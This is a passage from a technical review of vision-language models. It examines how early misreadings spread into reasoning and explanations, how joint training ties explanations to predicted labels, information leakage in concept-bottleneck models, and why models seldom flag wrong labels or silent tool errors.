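P(error spreads) = P(early error) × P(model builds on it | early error)

Both benchmarks measure only the second factor, how often a model builds on a misreading. If one description in ten contained a relevant misreading and the model built on 59% of those misreadings, about 6% of conversations would go wrong in this way. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical, and the 59% comes from a preliminary test of old models.

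Planted errors may also behave differently from natural ones. In MM-Snowball, the premise comes from the user, so some models may accept it out of deference rather than because of their own earlier output. A natural misreading tends to happen where the image is hard to read, which leaves less visual evidence to correct it later.

### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning, often several hundred tokens long, before they answer, which lets researchers study errors that nobody planted. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, three such models with 7 billion parameters each. They cut off the reasoning at different points, always at a comma, full stop or line break, and made the model answer immediately, so they could track how accuracy changed as the reasoning went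 on.

Reasoning improved accuracy at first, but the gains then levelled off and, on some benchmarks, partly reversed. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak, cancelling most of the earlier gain. The decline was smaller on mathematics and logic problems with simple diagrams.

Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 sort Vision-R1's wrong answers by their main error. Perception errors, such as misreading a chart or miscounting objects, made up 55.23%. Logical errors made up 33.05%, and the rest were knowledge errors or did not fit any category.

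In a sample of 500 failures checked by hand, fewer than 20 contained more than one type of error, and only seven had a perception error followed by a logical one. If that is typical, the reasoning that follows a misreading is usually valid. For example, a model might read 40 instead of 60 off a chart, do the arithmetic correctly and get the wrong answer. A reader could not find the mistake without looking at the chart.

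How many of these mistakes does the extra reasoning cause? Tian and colleagues report that 32.35% of the perception errors were recoverable, meaning that the model gave the right answer at some earlier cut. They acknowledge that this is a loose measure. With many cuts per problem, a model that is merely guessing will sometimes hit the right answer. Stricter figures are much lower:

| Point at which the reasoning stops | Errors recovered |
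|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% |
| 40% | 5.1% |
| 60% | 8.8% |
| 80% | 7.6% |
| Any of these four | 15.4% |

Stopping early would not have corrected most of the wrong answers, because either the misreading was there from the start or the model never had the right answer. The figures also leave out the correct answers that stopping early would make wrong. But some errors arise during the reasoning, more of them in the later part.

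### Does the model stop looking at the image?

The usual explanation for this decline is that the model draws less on the image as its own text grows. In an example from Vision-R1, Tian and colleagues measured the total share of attention that went to the image for each word the model wrote, and found that it fell steadily to near zero.

The same thing happens when several models work together. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Multi-Agent System*, studied agents that pass messages to each other about an image. Each agent receives the image and a written account from the agents before it, so if the first agent misreads a detail, the next one finds the mistake stated as fact. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the model they analysed most closely, the image's share of attention fell from 0.165 at the first turn to 0.099 at the tenth and 0.063 at the twentieth, while the share going to the prompt, which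 contains the other agents' messages, rose.

The loss was greatest in the middle layers of the network, where, according to earlier research, most of the exchange between image and text happens. Yu and colleagues showed that accuracy depends heavily on a small part of the image input in these layers. They chose one group of image tokens at random and others by how the attention to them changes from layer to layer, then removed part or all of one group at a time. Removing a quarter of the tokens whose attention peaks in the middle layers from those layers lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 52.9%, while removing a quarter of the random group lowered it only to 78.9%. In the deepest layers, removing any one group completely lowered accuracy by less than four points. The tokens with a middle-layer peak also became rarer, falling from 1.22% of the image tokens at the first turn to 0.10% at the twentieth.

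Attention shares always add up to 1, so the image's share tends to shrink as the text gets longer, even if nothing else changes. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that the model uses the image less. Tian and colleagues have better evidence. To test what the model could still perceive, they interrupted its reasoning at various points and asked it to judge simple claims about the picture, half of them true and half false. Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged them fairly well early in its reasoning, but its accuracy later approached 50%, which is what guessing would give.

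Showing the model the image again helps a little. When Tian and colleagues reinserted the image at four points in the reasoning, Vision-R1's average over ten benchmarks rose from 53.4% to 54.7%. Inserting sentences such as "I need to see the image" raised the 53.4% average to 54.0%. These small gains suggest that fading attention may not be the whole problem.

Rewarding a model during training for attending to the image made almost no difference. Its average score on six benchmarks was 51.8%, against 51.6% with ordinary training. A reward for correctly judging claims about the image raised the average to 56.0%. It appears that attention to the image is a sign that a model is using it well, and that increasing attention alone does not make the model use the image better.

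Zheng, Qian and colleagues, in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, also doubt that length explains why models usually invent more objects towards the end of a long description. If length alone were responsible, the position of these errors should not depend on what the text or image contains. But when the researchers cropped the images to about a third of their area, or added two sentences of description to the prompt, the invented objects appeared earlier.

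They suggest that when a model runs out of things it can recognise, it still tries to give a complete and coherent description without repeating itself, so it fills the gap with objects that would suit the scene. In both experiments there was less left to describe, so the model reached this point sooner. Their tests used older models, including LLaVA-1.5, and asked for general descriptions, but explaining a class probably creates a similar need to fill gaps. If a model has to give three reasons for "painted bunting" and can find only one in the photograph, it still has to supply two more.

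Zheng and colleagues also gave each image to the models with five different prompts. On average, about 30% of the invented objects appeared in only one response, and the rest came up again under other prompts. Asking a model again is therefore a weak check, because the same image can lead it to the same mistake.

### Does it help to explain first?

If a wrong class distorts the explanation after it, an obvious remedy is to have the model write the explanation first. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision–Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* with two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. They kept the instructions the same and changed only the order of the two output fields.

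In one task, the model decides whether a photograph supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. The order mattered most when the photograph contradicted the sentence, which is the case most similar to a wrong class. The scores below are F1, in percent, for these contradictions.

| Model | Explanation first | Answer first | Same answer in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, as released | 79.2 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
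| LLaVA-1.5, as released | 62.4 | 75.6 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, after fine-tuning | 87.4 | 88.4 | 93.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, after fine-tuning | 83.5 | 86.4 | 92.4 |

Explaining before answering greatly improved the performance of Qwen2.5-VL as released but worsened that of LLaVA-1.5. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), the order hardly mattered, though both models did slightly better when they answered first. The training examples included both orders, and their explanations always supported the right answer. The models therefore became better at the task and less sensitive to the order without being trained to handle wrong answers.

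The results on other tasks were mixed too. On 70 hard questions that require general knowledge, Qwen2.5-VL scored 80.0% when it explained first and 75.7% when it answered first, a difference of three questions. LLaVA-1.5 scored 65.7% when it explained first and 75.7% when it answered first. On the easy questions, the order made little difference for either model.

Liang and colleagues also used Winoground, a test in which two captions use the same words arranged differently and each fits one of two images. In one part, the model receives the second caption and must choose the matching image, which is always the second one. LLaVA-1.5 was right 0.8% of the time in either order, yet its answers in the two orders agreed 98.7% of the time. When the first image was the right one, it scored about 95%, because it chose the first image almost every time.

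High agreement between the two orders means that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. A program that printed "first image" without opening the files would score 100% for agreement and 0% for accuracy on this part of the test. An engineer who used agreement as a sign of reliability would trust LLaVA-1.5 most where it was nearly always wrong.

Whether Qwen2.5-VL explained or answered first changed which image it tended to choose, but had almost no effect on how often it was right. With the first caption, it scored 71.5% when it explained first and 42.5% when it answered first; with the second, it scored 55.5% and 82.5%, respectively. Averaged over both captions, the scores were 63.5% and 62.5%.

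Liang and colleagues treat agreement between a model's answers before and after its explanation as a sign that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If it did, they argue, the order should matter little. This is questionable, because an explanation that guides the answer should change it at least sometimes when it comes first, and a model that ignores its explanations would agree with itself perfectly. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, used other tests of whether explanations are consistent with a model's behaviour. Most of the vision-language models they tested did worse than text-only models.

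One question from Liang and colleagues shows how a misreading can enter an explanation that the model writes before its answer. The model sees a photograph of orange vehicles near aeroplanes and has to choose what the vehicles are for: police, shuttle, passengers or air traffic. The expected answer is air traffic.

- LLaVA-1.5 chose "air traffic" when it answered first. When it explained first, it began by writing that the vehicles were probably shuttles or trucks for passengers or luggage, and then chose "shuttle".
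- Qwen2.5-VL chose "shuttle" in both orders. After fine-tuning, its explanation-first reply opened by stating that the vehicles "are used to shuttle people around".
- Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL's explanation had ruled out passenger shuttles, and it chose "shuttle" all the same.
- After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 chose "air traffic" first and then explained that the vehicles were passenger shuttles.

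In the first case, the model's own opening sentence led it away from an answer it could otherwise give. In the last two cases, the explanation and the answer don't match at all, which would at least give a reader reason to doubt them.

The reasoning models that Tian and colleagues studied also write their explanation first, and more than half of Vision-R1's errors were still errors of perception. A model that explains first has no earlier choice of class to justify, but it is still pushed to stay consistent with the first thing it writes about the image. If that is wrong, the class it gives at the end will probably follow from the mistake.

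Explaining first may have another advantage that accuracy scores don't capture. When Qwen2.5-VL explained first, it more often replied with something like "None of the options provided" instead of choosing an option. Liang and colleagues count these replies among the formatting problems, since each question had a correct option. But that reply would be correct for a photograph that fits none of the available classes.

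## What joint training changes

Engineers can train recognition and explanation together in the hope that each improves the other. Joint training can reduce classification errors, but it can also tie the explanation more closely to the predicted class, so any remaining error is more likely to come with an explanation that supports it.

### Which loss changes which weights

For one training example, the joint loss is

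L = L_class(ŷ, y) + μ · L_text(e)

This is the formula from the first section divided by λ, so μ = 1/λ, and a larger μ gives the explanation more weight. The system's design determines which parameters each term can change.

| Design | Only the class loss changes | Only the text loss changes | Both losses change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | The recogniser | The text generator | Nothing |
| Shared image encoder, two outputs | The class layer | The text generator | The image encoder |
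| Single decoder | Nothing | Nothing | The whole decoder |

A shared encoder, which turns pixels into numbers, receives the sum of the gradients from the classification loss and the text loss. If the generator also takes the raw class scores as input, the gradient from the text loss reaches the class layer too.

However, joint training only makes a difference if gradients can flow from the language model back to the perception model. Kayser, Camburu and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, a benchmark for explained answers about images, note that joint training would make no difference to one of their four systems. Its generator receives the names of detected objects as fixed words, which gradients cannot pass through. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, built a single decoder that writes the answer and then the explanation, but they froze its image encoder. If that encoder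 misses the colour of a wing, training on the answer and explanation losses cannot correct it.

Where both gradients do reach the same weights, they can help or hinder each other. Let g_c and g_t be the gradients of the class loss and the text loss with respect to the shared weights. A training step of size η moves those weights by −η(g_c + μg_t), which changes the class loss by approximately

ΔL_class ≈ −η [ ‖g_c‖² + μ (g_c · g_t) ]

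The first part of the bracket always lowers the class loss. The second part lowers it further if g_c · g_t is positive, meaning the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. If they point in opposing directions and μ is large enough, the step makes recognition worse.

Suppose the reference explanation for a swallow mentions a brown wing and a white breast. An encoder that detects those colours more reliably will help both to generate the explanation and to classify the species. If the explanation also mentions the wire the bird is sitting on, training pushes the encoder towards detecting wires, which doesn't help classify the species and may use up capacity needed to detect feathers.

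### True labels in training, predicted labels in use

Joint training leaves one gap between training and use. For a single decoder that answers first, the loss on one example is

L = −log p(y | x) − Σₜ log p(wₜ | x, y, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

During training, the model receives the correct earlier words at each position (*teacher forcing*), so the second term contains the true class y. In use, the model receives its own earlier words, so ŷ replaces y.

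Suppose that partway through training, the model gives the swallow photograph a 60% chance of being a painted bunting. The first term lowers that probability. The second term still trains the model to continue from the correct answer, "cliff swallow". The model is therefore never trained on what to write about this photograph after "painted bunting", even though it would probably have produced those words.

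In the earlier systems that Sammani and colleagues describe, the explanation generator also trained on true answers and then received predicted ones. Their own model produces the answer and the explanation as one sequence, but it still trains on explanations that follow true answers and then has to explain predicted ones. Merging the two networks removes the handover between them but adds no examples of a wrong class, and the human explanations in the training data justify only correct answers.

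### Does the recogniser make fewer mistakes?

*e-ViL* tests this directly by training the answering part of three systems alone and then together with the explanation part. The three datasets were VQA-X, which has short questions about photographs; e-SNLI-VE, where the task is to decide whether a photograph supports a sentence; and VCR, which has multiple-choice questions about film stills. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first without and then with joint training.

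| System | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | Not compared | 69.7 → 69.2 | 38.5 → 39.0 |
| FME | Not compared | 71.4 → 73.7 | 35.7 → 48.9 |
| e-UG | 80.0 → 80.5 | 79.4 → 79.5 | 69.3 → 69.8 |

FME improved by 13.2 points on VCR, but this gain isn't typical. In five of the other six comparisons, the score changed by half a point or less. The cause of FME's gain is unclear. FME had the most room to improve, since guessing among four options gives 25%, but PJ-X started almost as low and gained very little.

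The gains may be small because the explanations add little information about the images beyond what the answers give. The researchers note that many explanations in VQA-X follow from the answer alone. If the answer is "surfing", then "because she is riding a wave on a surfboard" is a safe guess. They also trained GPT-2 to write explanations from the question and answer without any image, and it scored almost as well on automatic measures as the system that received object names. The scores were 37.8 without the image and 39.1 with object names on VQA-X, 43.6 and 44.0 on e-SNLI-VE, and 26.3 for both on VCR. When a generator can predict the text without the image, the text loss does little to change the image encoder. VCR doesn't fit this account well, though, because the two generators tied there and FME still made its large gain.

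Moving everything into a single decoder also had mixed results. NLX-GPT answered 83.1% of VQA-X questions correctly, compared with 80.5% for e-UG, but on e-SNLI-VE it scored 73.9%, compared with 79.5% for e-UG. The systems also differ in their image encoders and earlier training, so neither gap isolates the effect of joint training.

None of these figures describes the explanations that follow a wrong answer. *e-ViL* multiplies the share of correct answers by the average quality of their explanations, which gives jointly trained FME an overall score of 0.489 × 0.585 = 0.286 on VCR. Explanations for the 51% of answers that were wrong count as zero, however accurately they describe the image.

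### Does the explanation follow the label more closely?

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, studied this question with text alone. They used T5, a language model with 220 million parameters, on two kinds of task. In E-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In CoS-E, it answers common-sense questions with three options in version 1.0 and five in version 1.11.

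Their joint model wrote both the answer and a rationale. Their cascade reversed the order used in the bird system. One network wrote a rationale from the question, without training on the answers, and a second network chose an answer from that rationale. To measure how much each kind of rationale revealed, they trained a separate reader model on human rationales and tested whether it could recover the correct label from a rationale without seeing the question. For CoS-E, the reader also received the answer options.

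| Who wrote the rationale | E-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.67% | 84.84% | 68.63% |
| Joint model | 90.52% | 62.00% | 53.15% |
| First stage of the cascade | 89.11% | 53.47% | 45.45% |

The joint model's rationales pointed to the correct label more often on all three datasets, by about 8 points on CoS-E and 1.4 on E-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the difference is smaller on E-SNLI because it has far more training examples for each label, so a network can work out the label without explicit training on it.

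However, the reader was recovering the correct label, not the one the model had predicted. The comparison therefore cannot distinguish a model that scores higher because its text follows its own answer more closely from one that scores higher because it understands the question better and writes a better rationale.

In a second comparison, Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the reader the question as well as the rationale, and compared its accuracy with that of a model given only the question. On CoS-E v1.0, human rationales raised accuracy by 21.3 points, while the joint model's rationales lowered it by 6.2 points and the cascade's by 12.1. The reader was trained on reliable human rationales, so it probably relied too much on the generated ones, much as a generator trained on true labels relies on a wrong one.

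Wiegreffe and colleagues also ran two tests on the joint model itself to check whether it produces its label and rationale by related means, which is necessary for the rationale to be faithful.

The robustness equivalence test adds random noise to the numerical representation of the input and measures when the labels and rationales degrade. On CoS-E v1.0, both stayed fairly stable up to a noise variance of 15. Label accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. In one example, the model went from explaining that eating a hamburger with friends is fun to writing that "a hamburger is a hamburger". The other two datasets gave similar results.

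The feature importance agreement test used gradients to find the input words that most affected the label, removed the top 10%, 20% or 30%, retrained the model and measured the quality of its rationales. The reverse test removed the words that most affected the rationale and measured label accuracy. In both directions, removing the important words did more damage than removing the same number of random words.

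The model passed both tests, but the tests are easy to pass. Enough noise in the input would ruin the outputs of two unrelated networks at about the same noise level. Removing "hamburger" from a question about eating a hamburger would also make almost any system worse at answering the question or explaining the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues accept that the tested properties are necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

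### Why a closer tie can make things worse

When the label is wrong, a close tie carries the error into the text. Let ε be the share of cases in which the system predicts the wrong class, and let r be the probability that the text supports that wrong class. Then:

- share of consistent wrong explanations = ε · r
- share of wrong classes that the text fails to support = ε · (1 − r)

In a cascade with ε = 30% and r = 80%, consistent wrong explanations make up 24% of the output, and the text and the class do not match in another 6%. If joint training lowers ε to 28% and raises r to 95%, the system makes fewer mistakes, but consistent wrong explanations rise to 26.6%. Mismatches, which could have alerted a reader to an error, fall to 1.4%.

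To break even at r = 95%, joint training would have to lower the error rate from 30% to 25.3%. A gain as large as FME's on VCR would be more than enough, but the half-point gains typical in *e-ViL* would be too small. The values of r here are invented, and no study in this section measured r for a cascade and a joint model on the same images.

The mechanism should carry over to images, because a vision-language model also writes its explanation word by word and trains with the true answer in place. The effects may differ in size, because the evidence in a text task is made of words, as the explanation is. With an image, the explanation can stay close to the answer and the wording of the question without reflecting what the picture shows.

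Sammani and colleagues provide some evidence from images. They trained a model to recover the answer from the question and a human explanation, then tested it on NLX-GPT's explanations. With NLX-GPT's explanations it recovered 77.8% of the answers on VQA-X and 73.4% on e-SNLI-VE, compared with 86.4% and 93.1% with human explanations. NLX-GPT's explanations therefore contain much of the information about the answer, but without a separately trained system for comparison, we can't tell how much joint training contributed.

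They also gave the model five different images that suited the same text. On a scale where 100 means identical, the explanations had an average similarity of 47.8 on VQA-X and 67.2 on e-SNLI-VE. Some similarity is reasonable, since similar explanations may fit five photographs of healthy meals. Still, the higher figure on e-SNLI-VE is a reason to suspect that the text shapes the explanation more than the image does.

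### Information that leaks through the concepts

In some systems, the recognition stage passes on a list of readable attributes, such as "red belly" or "brown wing", and people treat the list as the explanation. The concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues work this way. They can be trained in three ways, but only joint training lets the final loss change the recognition stage, which can alter what an attribute score means.

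A small example shows how. Suppose there are four equally common species. A and B have red bellies, and C and D do not. Identifying the species takes 2 bits of information, and the true answer to "red belly?" provides 1 bit. A jointly trained first stage could give the four species these scores:

| Species | True "red belly" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.95 |
| B | Yes | 0.80 |
| C | No | 0.20 |
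| D | No | 0.05 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the attribute is 100% accurate. But the exact value also identifies the species, and the second stage can learn to use it as a code, which is called *information leakage*. A person who sees "red belly: yes" for species B would assume that the model used the belly colour, when it used the difference between 0.80 and 0.95, so the explanation is grounded but unfaithful.

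Correcting a score can then make the model's prediction worse. If someone replaces B's score of 0.80 with 1, the second stage classifies the bird as species A. Koh and colleagues saw this kind of failure when grading arthritis from knee X-rays. Supplying the true attributes lowered the error considerably in most of their models, but slightly raised it in a joint model that gave the attributes very little weight (λ = 0.01).

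Leakage could also produce the consistent wrong explanations described earlier. A jointly trained model may recognise a painted bunting from its overall look and raise the "red belly" score because this helps the second stage. The model then derives the attribute from the class, although the reader takes the attribute as evidence for the class. If the model mistakes a swallow for a painted bunting, the "red belly" attribute will agree with the wrong class.

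Joint training isn't the only cause of this link. For the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labeled as having them. Even a first stage trained alone learns from such labels to report how the species usually looks. Their joint model also didn't rely heavily on leaked information about the background. When they pasted each species onto its own type of scenery for training and shuffled the scenery for testing, the joint and independent models each misidentified 48.2% of birds, compared with 62.7% for an ordinary end-to-end network.

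### Measuring the leak

Accuracy alone does not reveal leakage, as the four-species example shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, therefore compare the information in a predicted attribute with the information in the true one. For attribute i, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) )

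Here cᵢ is the true attribute, ĉᵢ is the predicted score, I measures shared information as before, and H(y) is the information needed to identify the class. In the four-species example, the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A second, similar score measures how much extra information the attributes carry about one another.

Parisini and colleagues found almost no leakage in models trained independently that passed on yes-or-no attributes. In jointly trained models, leakage fell as λ rose but never reached zero, and above a λ of about 10, the models either became less accurate or leaked more. Passing on raw scores instead of probabilities made leakage harder to reduce.

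They also compared pairs of joint models with similar accuracy. On one artificial dataset, two models predicted the attributes with 99.3% and 99.5% accuracy and the final label with 99.0% and 99.1%. When given the true attributes, the first model predicted the label as accurately as a label predictor trained on them, while the second was 30 percentage points less accurate. Across models trained on the bird dataset, the leakage score had a correlation of 0.72 with this kind of accuracy loss.

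In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed another information-based measure, which behaved as expected on synthetic data and in early tests on joint models. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of the leakage such measures are meant to detect, in which a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the attribute "young" because the team helps it predict "male".

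A low leakage score is not always good news. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the scores of four designs, each from a single training run:

| Design | Leakage from the label | Leakage between attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Vector for each attribute (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

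The energy-based model leaked almost nothing because it predicts the label from the image, not from its attributes. The attributes therefore don't explain the prediction, even though they are free of hidden information. Choosing a model by leakage score alone would favor the one whose explanations have the least effect on its predictions.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues for allowing some leakage because lists of attributes are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without an attribute for scales must either get that information some other way or make more mistakes. In tests on the bird dataset, models that restricted leakage lost more accuracy when they had fewer attributes. The paper also reports that leaky models can still respond well to corrections if their training includes cases with all the attributes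 corrected.

This is a good argument for letting the model use more information, but it does little for the person reading the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a reader can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, and replies that the same is true of any model with an incomplete list of attributes. But a model without leakage at least uses only the listed attributes, and the missing scales show up as lower accuracy. Leakage restores the accuracy, which makes the gap in the explanation harder to see.

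The same problem affects neural module networks, which answer a question by chaining small networks with named jobs, such as finding the dogs in a picture and then counting them. If training rewards only the final answer, nothing forces each module to do the job in its name. Subramanian and colleagues found in 2020 that the modules' intermediate outputs often differed from what they were supposed to produce. Also training the modules on their own tasks brought these outputs much closer to their intended meaning, with little loss of accuracy.

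### When the answer and the explanation come apart

Sharing weights does not guarantee that the answer and the explanation agree. Sammani and colleagues report that NLX-GPT sometimes gives a wrong answer with a correct explanation, or the reverse. When asked whether it was raining in one photograph, the model replied "no because the ground is wet and the sky is grey". They do not count these failures, so their examples show that such disagreement is possible but not how common it is.

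Sammani and colleagues suspect that the loss causes this failure because it weights every word equally. With a one-word answer and a 12-word explanation, the answer accounts for only one of 13 terms, so a model can remove most of its loss by writing good explanations, even if it sometimes gets the answer wrong. They tried giving the answer more weight, among other remedies, but none helped. A mismatch between answer and explanation is less dangerous for a reader than a consistent error, since an explanation that mentions wet ground is an obvious reason to doubt the answer "no".

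Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, keep the class and the text partly separate within one language model. Their system handles only text, such as the notes that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. It has two outputs, or heads:

- The classification head reads the model's internal state after the last word of the input and gives a probability, before the model has written any explanation.
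- The language head writes an explanation and then states a label in words.

Training minimises the unweighted sum of the class and text losses, which is the joint loss with μ = 1, and both gradients reach the shared weights. When Yoon and colleagues trained the model on the class loss alone, agreement between its written labels and its classifications fell from the start, and after the 11th pass through the data it could produce little but strings of word fragments. Training on the class loss had overwritten weights that the model needed for language.

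The model trained with both losses kept its ability to write. A second language model inferred a label from each explanation, as a test of whether the explanations matched the model's written labels. The inferred and written labels disagreed in 0.03% of cases for predicting death within 30 days of leaving hospital, 0.18% for predicting death within 90 days, and 4.8% for checking claims about clinical trials.

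The two heads agreed less often. Their Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.61 on both mortality tasks and 0.87 on the claims. Disagreement between the heads could serve as a warning that the model did not settle on one answer.

These are measures of consistency, and the system was often wrong. On the 30-day task, at the standard threshold of 0.5, the classification head identified only 14% of the patients who died. Many of those deaths were probably impossible to predict from the notes, so a miss doesn't necessarily mean the model misread them. But the model's explanations almost never contradict its written labels, so when the language head wrongly labels a patient "alive", it will nearly always give a coherent explanation of why the patient should survive.

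## Why the language component seldom reports the error

The text that Yoon and colleagues' model writes almost never contradicts its label, so a reader gets no warning when the label is wrong. A sentence such as "this bird does not look like a painted bunting" would be enough. Language components seldom write such sentences, for several possible reasons that can act together. Their training examples may not contain such sentences. They may not receive the information they need, or may receive it and not use it. They may be poor at detecting errors, or may have learned to answer whatever the input.

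### Training examples that never object

When Yoon and colleagues built their training data, they filtered out explanations whose predicted label disagreed with the patient's actual outcome. For each patient, a language model read the discharge note and wrote an explanation with a predicted label. It had up to five attempts, and the researchers kept the first well-formed explanation whose label matched the outcome. If every attempt failed, they dropped the patient. In the development set for predicting death within 30 days, this removed 138 of the 302 patients who died, but only 101 of the 7,203 who survived.

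The filter sensibly removes cases that the notes cannot explain, such as a patient who leaves hospital in a stable condition and dies in a car crash on the way home. Any explanation of that death based on the notes would be invented. But the model could have learned from these cases to write that the notes do not support the label.

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tested how much such missing examples matter. They paired each question about an image with four inputs: the correct image, a black one, a wrong image from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong image from a different domain. For the last three, a good response points out the problem, while an unsupported answer treats the image as if it showed what the question asks about.

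The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of these examples. The table gives the percentage of unsupported answers for each kind of bad input, and the percentage of correct images on which the model wrongly declined to answer.

| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same domain | Wrong image, other domain | All bad inputs | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
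| None (model as released) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 44.7 | 1.6 |
| Correct images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 96.4 | 0.0 |
| Correct and black images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 61.1 | 0.0 |
| Correct images, plus refusals of unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds of input | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 22.2 |

The explanation datasets in the previous sections resemble the second row, because they pair each image with a label and a reason that fit it. After this kind of training, the model answered almost every question that could not be answered from its image. Adding examples with black images taught it to decline only black images. Training it to refuse unanswerable questions about correct images also helped little, so the model seems to need examples in which the image itself is the problem.

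A wrong image from the same domain, such as a swallow shown with a question about a painted bunting's belly, is the closest match to a wrong class. It was also the hardest case after full training. The improvement had a drawback, because the model then declined to answer for 22.2% of the correct images. A language model graded the responses and, compared with human raters, counted too many as unsupported, but both ranked the five versions that the researchers checked in the same order.

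Ahmed and colleagues explain the second row with a short derivation. Let q be the question, a the answer and x the image, and let H measure the uncertainty that remains about the answer. The lowest average loss a model can reach is H(a | q, x) if it uses the image and H(a | q) if it ignores it. The difference is

H(a | q) − H(a | q, x) = I(a; x | q)

which is the information that the image adds once the question is known. When the question nearly gives the answer away, this is close to zero, and training hardly penalises a model for ignoring the image. The text-only GPT-2 in *e-ViL*, which explained answers almost as well as a system with object names, was in this position.

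In a more extreme case, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without any images. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model they tested and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

The second part of the derivation covers inputs left out of training. If no example pairs a question with a wrong image, the loss doesn't depend on what the model would write for such a pair. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had filled in the most likely image for the question, which after the words "painted bunting" would be one of a painted bunting.

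*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found a similar failure with classic visual illusions: many models kept the same answer after the picture was changed to make that answer wrong. The paper lists missing counterfactual examples in training as one of five possible causes, so the result is consistent with this explanation but does not rule out the other four.

### When the conflict never reaches the text generator

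Better training examples cannot help a generator that receives only the predicted label, because its input is the same for a real painted bunting and a swallow mislabelled as one. At most, it could learn to add the same general warning to every "painted bunting" explanation.

The label also comes with no sign that it is wrong. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) calls such errors silent, unlike a crash or an error message. In the paper's first experiment, five language models answered 300 arithmetic problems using a calculator that gave wrong results. The researchers had replaced a digit, changed the size of the number or flipped its sign. The models often copied the wrong result and invented a justification for it, and their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator.

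These models could do much of the arithmetic themselves, so they had the means to find the conflict. A warning that the tool can make mistakes helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised accuracy from 46% to 81% for GPT-3.5, from 60% to 84% for Command-R+, and from 86% to 89% for GPT-4. Detection alone was easier. When Sun and colleagues asked the models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 were right at least 92% of the time, even without a warning.

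Their second experiment is closer to the bird system. In a simulated household, an object detector may mistake a tomato for an apple, and the next stage then plans its actions around an apple. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the camera image and the detector's output, which they had to accept or reject in 214 cases. Their F1 scores were between 56 and 69 out of 100, depending on the prompt. These scores are poor, because if half of the outputs were wrong and the score measured how well a model found them, a model that rejected every output would score 67.

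Adding the detector's confidence scores lowered F1 by two to four points compared with the plain prompt. Passing on a recogniser's confidence scores therefore does not necessarily help the next stage avoid errors. The 60/40 example in the section on wrong class labels assumed that the generator combines such numbers correctly, but these two models apparently did not.

The models in *Tools Fail* are now old, but silent errors still cause trouble for language-model agents, which call other programs to complete a task. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that silent errors were the hardest kind to handle. It cites a benchmark, ToolMaze, in which agents recovered least often when a tool's output was wrong without an explicit error, because they trusted the output too much.

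*Outcome Monitors* (2026) tested an automatic checker on faults copied from real incidents. The checker found 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. "Painted bunting" is a fault of the second kind, because it is a valid bird name where a bird name belongs. Wrong values affected later steps in about one in five of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two-thirds of those runs still passed the final test.

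### Visual information that the text does not use

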